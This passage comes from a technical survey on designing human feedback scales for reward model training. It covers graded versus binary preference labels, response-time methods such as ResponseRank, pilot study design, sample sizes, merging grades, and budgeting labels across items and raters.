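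The team also replaced a quarter, half or three-quarters of the training pairs with ties while keeping the total number the same. This usually improved accuracy on similar data by about a point but had no consistent effect on RewardBench.

### Inferring strength instead of asking for it

*ResponseRank*, from December 2025, tries to learn how strong a preference is from response times, which developers may already have. People tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference, so this could avoid the need for an extra question. But some raters are faster than others, and long answers take longer to read. *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by the same rater, and uses only their order.

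Suppose a rater took 1.2 seconds to choose one answer and 2.3 seconds to choose another. The method assumes that the first preference is stronger, so the first pair should have a larger score difference. It also adds a fixed value of 0 at the end of the ranking, because the preferred answer in each pair should have the higher score. The probability of the ranking comes from the Plackett–Luce model, which picks the items one at a time. If the score differences are 2 and 1, the probability is

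e² / (e² + e¹ + e⁰) × e¹ / (e¹ + e⁰) = 0.67 × 0.73 = 0.49

If the faster choice had the smaller difference, the probability would be only 0.22. Training makes the observed rankings more probable, so it moves the differences toward the observed order. With a single pair in the group, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model. The developer has to decide which comparisons to group together, but doesn't have to assign a number to any grade.

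In simulations where response times did reflect preference strength, *ResponseRank* matched Bradley–Terry training with 61–83% as much data. It also estimated the relative sizes of the differences better. A method that converted times directly into strengths did worse than training that ignored them, because it couldn't adjust for some raters being faster than others.

On real data, response times didn't help. The raters for MultiPref also graded their preferences and wrote justifications, which may have obscured the link between response time and preference strength. The raters' own grades, "slight" or "clear", raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 0.6 points over 30 runs, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.414). This is the most carefully repeated test of human grades, but it may understate their benefit, because the scale had only two strengths and *ResponseRank* can learn from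 them only when a group contains both.

Agreement between the four raters of each pair, which produced the 3.0-point gain, worked much better and matched Bradley–Terry training with about 30% fewer pairs. Unlike a single rater's grade, agreement also shows which preferences other people share, but the developer has to pay for several labels per pair.

The team also trained simulated robots and a simulated driving agent, using differences in the true reward as the strength signal. The agents generally did better with *ResponseRank*, but many of the differences were within the margin of error.

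### Sliders for teaching robots

Some of the more encouraging evidence that people can usefully report the strength of their preferences comes from robotics. In *Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (2021), Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues had people compare two robot movements by moving a slider to show how much they preferred one. Their learning method, which models how people use the slider, performed better in simulations than learning from plain choices, and two user studies also suggested that the slider made learning more effective. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) followed up on this work. It represents each answer as a number from −1 to 1 and develops a way to choose the most informative questions.

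This result may not carry over to chatbots. The robot learns one person's preferences from a few questions, so each answer matters a great deal and differences between raters don't arise. A chatbot's reward model learns from thousands of labels by many people, each of whom may use the slider differently.

### Are the grades worth paying for?

None of these experiments held the cost of labeling fixed. Most of the tests with human grades compared training on graded labels with training on the same labels without their strengths. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* used equal numbers of simulated labels, for which finer grades cost nothing extra. These results are relevant to a developer who already has grades, but they don't show whether a developer should pay to collect them.

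Grading takes longer than binary labeling, so a fair test would give the binary version more pairs, about 10% more for long answers. The threshold model predicts that four grades would still do better, since using them is equivalent to collecting at least roughly a quarter more binary labels. But a quarter more data usually improves a reward model only a little, which fits the small gains from human grades.

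Accuracy may also be the wrong measure, because RewardBench tests only which response a reward model prefers, not by how much. The experiments on willingness to pay aimed to make reward models better at weighing large improvements against small ones, and a model could become much better at this without gaining any accuracy on RewardBench.

A developer who already has grades should start with a model that ignores them, then try weights, which take one line of code and did at least as well as margins in the HelpSteer2 experiments. The ordered logit is more suitable if the sizes of the score differences matter, and it can include ties as the tie models do. Each version is worth training several times, because the differences between penalties are often no larger than the differences between runs.

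## Testing a scale before collecting the data

Published experiments can narrow the choice of scale, but they used other people's raters, prompts and instructions. Before paying for the full dataset, a developer can test two or three scales on a small part of the real task. The pilot must be larger than one might expect, and some obvious ways to interpret its results are misleading.

### Running the pilot

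Suppose a developer is choosing between thumbs and a five-point rating for a chatbot's answers.

1. Get a trusted judgement of every answer in the pilot. For code, this could be whether it passes its tests. For most answers, it will be the average verdict of several experts with plenty of time. The experts should use neither of the formats under test (they could score answers from 0 to 100), since a shared format could favor one side.
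2. Assign each rater to one format at random, and have both groups judge the same answers in a random order.
3. Give every rater the same number of answers, as Riley and colleagues recommend. Otherwise the fastest raters supply most of the labels.
4. Show raters some of the answers again after a delay, preferably on another day.
5. Record the time each label takes and every answer that a rater skips.
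6. On half of the answers, calculate the average trusted score for each label. Use these averages to predict the trusted scores of the other half, then swap the halves and repeat. The better format is the one with the smaller errors for the rater time it used.

Prediction error means the same thing for any number of levels, whereas agreement statistics can favor either scale depending on the formula.

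*A randomised comparison of a four- and a five-point scale version* (Østerås, Gulbrandsen and colleagues, 2008) reports a large trial of this kind in health research. The researchers mailed a questionnaire about difficulty with 39 activities to 6,108 people in a Norwegian municipality, and a computer randomly assigned each person four or five answer levels. About 54% of each group replied, and people skipped 3.3% of the questions with four levels and 2.6% with five, so the extra level didn't discourage people from answering. Answers were more consistent with one another on five levels, but both versions correlated about equally well with other measures of health. The trial didn't repeat the questionnaire, time the answers or compare them with a trusted judgement, so it can't show which version was more accurate.

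*Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026) describes a pilot that tried yes-or-no, graded and pairwise questions for judging whether a model's reply was reasonable. The team chose yes-or-no questions because raters struggled to rank one reasonable reply above another consistently. That format suits a question about whether a reply makes sense at all. But raters will disagree about two similar replies in any format, so low agreement on close pairs is weak evidence against comparisons.

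### How large the pilot must be

Mondal, Vanbelle and colleagues (2024), in *Review of sample size determination methods for the intraclass correlation coefficient*, compare several formulas for the uncertainty in an estimate of reliability. When n answers each have two labels, the simplest formula reduces to

standard error = (1 − r²) / √n

where r is the reliability. The table applies it to a reliability of 0.6. The last column shows how far apart two formats must be for a pilot to detect the difference four times out of five.

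| Repeated answers per format | Margin of error (95%) | Detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.18 | 0.36 |
| 100 | ±0.13 | 0.25 |
| 200 | ±0.09 | 0.18 |
| 400 | ±0.06 | 0.13 |

This formula is good enough for planning, but Mondal and colleagues found that its confidence intervals were unreliable in samples of up to 100. Intervals based on the F distribution were more reliable.

Sample sizes borrowed from medicine are usually too small for testing a feedback scale. *Clinical measurement of the thoracic kyphosis* cites 19 people, measured twice, as enough to tell a reliability of 0.9 from 0.7, and 46 as enough to tell 0.9 from 0.8. Single labels of AI outputs are rarely that reliable, and a developer comparing two formats has to estimate two reliabilities instead of one. In Preston and Colman's data, a single answer has a reliability of 0.43 on a three-point scale and 0.53 on a seven-point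 scale, and detecting that difference would take over 900 repeats per format. With a few hundred repeats, a developer can therefore rule out a format that doesn't work but can't tell which of two working formats is better.

Comparing formats by how well they predict the trusted judgement takes fewer labels. If noise and quality have equal variance, thumbs ratings should correlate with true quality at about 0.56 and five-point ratings at about 0.68. By a standard power calculation, detecting that difference four times out of five would take about 370 answers, each labelled once in each format. It would take more if the experts also make mistakes. Detecting the difference between five and seven levels would take more than 15,000 answers, so there is little point in piloting both.

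The number of raters also matters. Suppose some raters are better than others, and their individual correlations with the trusted judgement have a standard deviation of 0.15. With five raters per format, randomly assigning raters would by itself typically produce a difference of 0.09 between the formats, nearly as large as the effect the developer is looking for. With 20 raters per format, the difference would be 0.05. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also found that analyses need more raters once they account for each person's habits across items. For one dataset of toxic comments, the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

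A usable pilot of two formats might therefore have 40 raters, 400 answers and 200 repeats per format, for a total of 1,200 labels. At a minute each, these would take 20 hours of rater time. If the comparisons were as slow as those in CH-Wang and colleagues' experiment, they would take 140 hours, and the developer might do better to skip the pilot and start with a graded scale.

### Warning signs

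| Sign | What it suggests | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Levels that nobody uses | Too many levels, unclear wording, or no outputs of that quality | Whether the trusted scores cover that part of the range |
| Neighboring levels that swap on repetition | Raters can't tell the two levels apart | Whether the two levels have different average trusted scores |
| Grades piled at one end | Badly placed levels, or outputs that are nearly all good | Whether the trusted scores also pile up there |
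| Grades that drift over a session | Tired raters or shifting standards | Whether late labels predict the trusted scores less well |
| Labels that follow length or style | Raters are judging the surface | Whether padding an answer changes its grade |

It is easy to read too much into unused levels. In *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*, Lewis and Sauro discuss a telephone survey by John Dawes in which people answered eight questions on a scale of 5, 7 or 10 points. On average, people used 58% of the points on the 5-point scale, 51% on the 7-point scale and 40% on the 10-point scale, although the number of points they used rose from 2.9 to 4.0. A survey textbook treats the falling percentages as an argument against long scales, but eight answers on a 101-point scale could cover at most 8% of it, however well people understood it. A level is worth removing only if no rater uses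 it across hundreds of varied outputs.

Some swapping between grades is normal, since even closely matching impressions (a correlation of 0.86) lead to the same five-point grade only about half the time. Lewis and Sauro quote the psychologist Jum Nunnally, who argued in 1978 that adding points to a scale adds error, but the real differences it captures grow faster than the error. Lewis and Sauro also say they know of no evidence that reliability ever falls as points increase, which goes a little too far given Preston and Colman's weak evidence against the 101-point scale.

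A better test is whether two neighboring grades mean different things. If answers graded 3 have an average trusted score of 51 and those graded 4 average 53, the developer can probably merge the two grades. If the averages are 51 and 64, raters are making a real distinction, with ordinary noise. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters graded the similarity of two AI responses on a five-point scale and later saw some pairs again in reverse order. No grade moved by more than one point. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because two random grades would be within one point of each other 52% of the time.

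When grades cluster at one end of a scale, the developer can add levels there. *Improvement of psychometric properties of a scale measuring inpatient satisfaction with care* describes a hospital questionnaire that replaced four levels, from "not at all" to "absolutely", with three favorable levels (excellent, very good and good) and two unfavorable ones (moderate and poor). The same pattern could work for grading a chatbot whose answers are mostly acceptable. If the experts also find nearly all the answers excellent, the developer needs comparisons between answers or harder prompts instead of new levels.

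Drift is easy to see because the answers appear in random order, and the average grade should therefore stay about the same throughout. Suppose it falls from 3.6 in the first ten answers to 3.2 in the last ten. If the late grades predict the trusted scores as well as the early ones do, the raters have become stricter, and a few practice answers at the start may fix it. If the late grades predict them less well, the sessions are probably too long.

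To check for bias toward length or style, the developer can compare answers with the same trusted score and see whether longer ones get higher grades. But experts may share the bias, so the pilot should also include answers that differ only in padding. The similarity study also used pairs of identical responses to catch inattention and three pairs designed to reveal a halo effect. Raters forced to choose between identical answers should pick each side about half the time. If the split is clearly uneven, they favor one side of the screen.

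### Merging fine grades afterwards

A cheaper test needs only one group of raters. The developer collects fine grades, merges them into fewer levels, and checks how much less accurately the merged labels predict the trusted judgement than the original grades do.

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) is the largest test of this kind. It uses 888,328 forecasts from a tournament in which 1,832 people estimated the chances of political events, such as a candidate winning an election. The researchers divided the range from 0% to 100% into two, three or seven equal bins, rounded each forecast to the midpoint of its bin, and measured how much this increased the squared error. The table shows the median increase across questions.

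| Forecasters | Seven levels | Three levels | Two levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1.2% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.2% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in groups | 2.4% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| "Superforecasters" (top 2% each year) | 10.2% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Skilled forecasters lost far more from rounding. This is partly because their errors were small to begin with. If someone gives a 98% chance to an event that then happens, rounding the forecast to 75% raises the squared error from 0.0004 to 0.0625. But Friedman and colleagues also estimated the fewest levels each person's forecasts could be rounded to without detectable harm, and the average for superforecasters was 11.3. About an hour of training in probability added roughly 0.65 levels, while education and skill with numbers made no clear difference. People who made more forecasts also scored higher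 on this measure, partly because small losses were easier to detect. For AI feedback, this suggests running the merging test after raters are trained, and separately for experts and crowdworkers.

Rounding sometimes helped, as when rounding ordinary forecasters' most extreme predictions to seven levels reduced the median error by 0.5%, probably because people were too confident. If raters give too many 1s and 5s, merging those grades with their neighbors might likewise do no harm.

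How the developer merges the grades matters too. In *Comparison of two rating scales with the orofacial esthetic scale*, Pattanaik, John and colleagues (2022) merged ratings from 0 to 10 into five levels in six different ways. The ratings came from 2,078 dental patients, who had rated the appearance of their own face and teeth. Five of the six ways kept 98–99% of the statistical information, but the other kept only 88% because it lost detail near the top of the scale, where most of the patients were.

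These figures are for a total of seven answers, which hides some of the loss from merging grades. For a single question about facial appearance, the merged grades correlated with the originals at 0.97 under the best merging and 0.87 under the worst. The single-question figures are more relevant to a developer who collects one label per output.

Merging labels shows what a developer would lose by discarding detail that raters have already given. It doesn't show how raters would have answered on a coarse scale, where they might have put the cut points elsewhere, answered faster, or thought less carefully. Kagrecha and colleagues overlook this when they cite Friedman and colleagues as finding that people forecast more accurately when allowed to use finer scales. Friedman and colleagues list among their caveats that nobody in their forecasting tournament had to use a coarse scale.

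The Norwegian trial shows that the difference is real. Both versions began with "no difficulty", but the four-level version continued with "some difficulty" and the five-level version with "mild difficulty" and "moderate difficulty". For understanding spoken messages, 81.6% chose "no difficulty" on the four-level version and 71.2% on the five-level version. The share was lower on the five-level version for 38 of the 39 activities and equal for the other. Merging all the other levels into "any difficulty" would therefore give different results depending on which version people had seen. A mild option apparently led people to report problems they would otherwise have left out. "Much difficulty" had the same wording in both versions. Østerås and colleagues point out that it was less common on the five-level version for 24 activities, but 24 out of 39 could easily be chance.

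Raters might give a thumbs up to an answer with a small flaw, but a 3 out of 5 if they had the choice. If merging the fine grades into coarser ones hardly affects prediction, the developer has good reason to try the coarse format on a random group of raters. If merging makes prediction much worse, the fine grades are worth keeping, and a pilot of the coarse format is probably unnecessary.

### When a finer scale pays for itself

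By the earlier calculation for normally distributed values, a binary label is worth 0.64 exact reports of what the rater perceived, and a five-level label is worth 0.92. The value of an hour of rating is proportional to

efficiency / (time per label × variance of the noise)

Since 0.92/0.64 is about 1.44, five levels are the better choice unless they raise the time per label or the noise variance by about 44%. If both rise, their factors multiply, so labels that take 20% longer and have 20% more noise variance reach that threshold (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

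| | 60-second comparison, 2 seconds added | 4-second thumb, 1 second added |
|---|---|---|
| Binary labels per hour | 60 | 900 |
| Five-level labels per hour | 58 | 720 |
| Binary labels, in exact reports | 38 | 576 |
| Five-level labels, in exact reports | 53 | 662 |
| Advantage of five levels | 39% | 15% |

Grading a comparison stops being worthwhile if it takes raters more than 26 extra seconds, and the limit for a thumb rating is 1.8 extra seconds. If users give the ratings voluntarily, five levels are worse than a thumb only if they reduce the number of responses by more than about 30%.

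The noise limit of 44% applies when a developer estimates the quality of one output from many labels. If each label is for a different output, the limit applies to the total variance in what raters perceive, which includes real differences in quality. When quality and noise contribute equally to this variance, noise must rise by 88% to raise the total by 44%.

These efficiencies also assume well-placed cut points. For the earlier chatbot with 84% of its answers in the top category, the ratio is only 1.07 (0.47/0.44). Spending five seconds on a rating instead of four would waste time until the developer corrected the levels.

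After a pilot, the developer can use measured values instead. Suppose the squared correlation with the trusted judgement is 0.40 for five-point ratings and 0.30 for thumbs. These values already reflect any extra noise. Their ratio is 1.33, so the five-point rating is worth using if it takes less than 33% longer.

### Dividing the budget among items, raters and levels

Whether extra levels or a second rater adds more information depends on how reliable the raters are. If two raters' perceptions correlate at 0.5, as in the earlier example where noise and quality have equal variance, their binary labels correlate at (2/π) × arcsin(0.5), or 1/3. One label accounts for 0.32 of the variance in true quality, so two labels together account for 2 × 0.32 / (1 + 1/3), or 0.48. The table repeats the calculation for less and more reliable raters.

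| Reliability of what raters perceive | One binary label | One five-level label | Two binary labels, different raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| 0.8 | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.64 |

A second opinion is worth slightly more than extra levels when raters are noisy, and less when they are reliable. But two binary comparisons take 120 seconds and one graded comparison takes 62, so the graded label is worth much more per second in all three rows. For thumbs ratings, two binary labels take eight seconds and one graded label takes five, and the graded label is still worth more per second.

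The time saved is usually best spent on new items. *Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) proves that, when comparing the accuracy of two systems that give yes-or-no answers, one label on each of many items works better than a majority vote on fewer items if the budget is large enough. For example, if each label is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right 78% of the time, which makes the measured gap between the two systems 1.42 times as large. Labeling three times as many items once each helps more, because it divides the random error by √3, or 1.73. The result assumes that raters are right more often than not on every item, and it can fail if new items are expensive, as they might be when experts have to write the prompts.

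Real labels show a similar pattern. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) found that, in three sets of emotion labels, a second extra label on the same item improved predictions only 32–38% as much as the first. Spreading labels over more items did better at all 15 budgets tested, significantly so at 14.

The advice changes if the developer wants to know how opinion is divided. Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, simulated comparisons of two models based on datasets about subjects such as toxicity and chatbot safety. In every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, and the smallest sufficient total almost always included more than ten labels per item. Having more labels per item helped most with measures that compare the whole distribution of answers. Some of this benefit comes from the setup, because each simulated model gave as many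 responses per item as there were raters, so adding raters also made the measurement of the models more precise. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) likewise found that adding raters worked better for two measures, while adding items worked better for counting which model won each item.

For training, the best mix of labels may also depend on the budget. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared good labels at $1 each with poor ones at $0.10. Buying only poor labels worked best with budgets of $64 or less, and buying only good ones worked best above $1,024. Graded labels cost only slightly more than binary ones, so the budget matters less when choosing a scale than when choosing between experts and crowdworkers.

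A developer with 100 hours for 60-second comparisons could collect 6,000 binary labels or about 5,800 graded ones, which take slightly longer. A reasonable plan is to collect one graded label on each of 5,000 pairs, have a second rater judge 500 of them, and repeat 300 with the original rater to check for drift. If the developer wants to know how opinion is divided, 12 raters could each grade about 480 pairs in the same hours.
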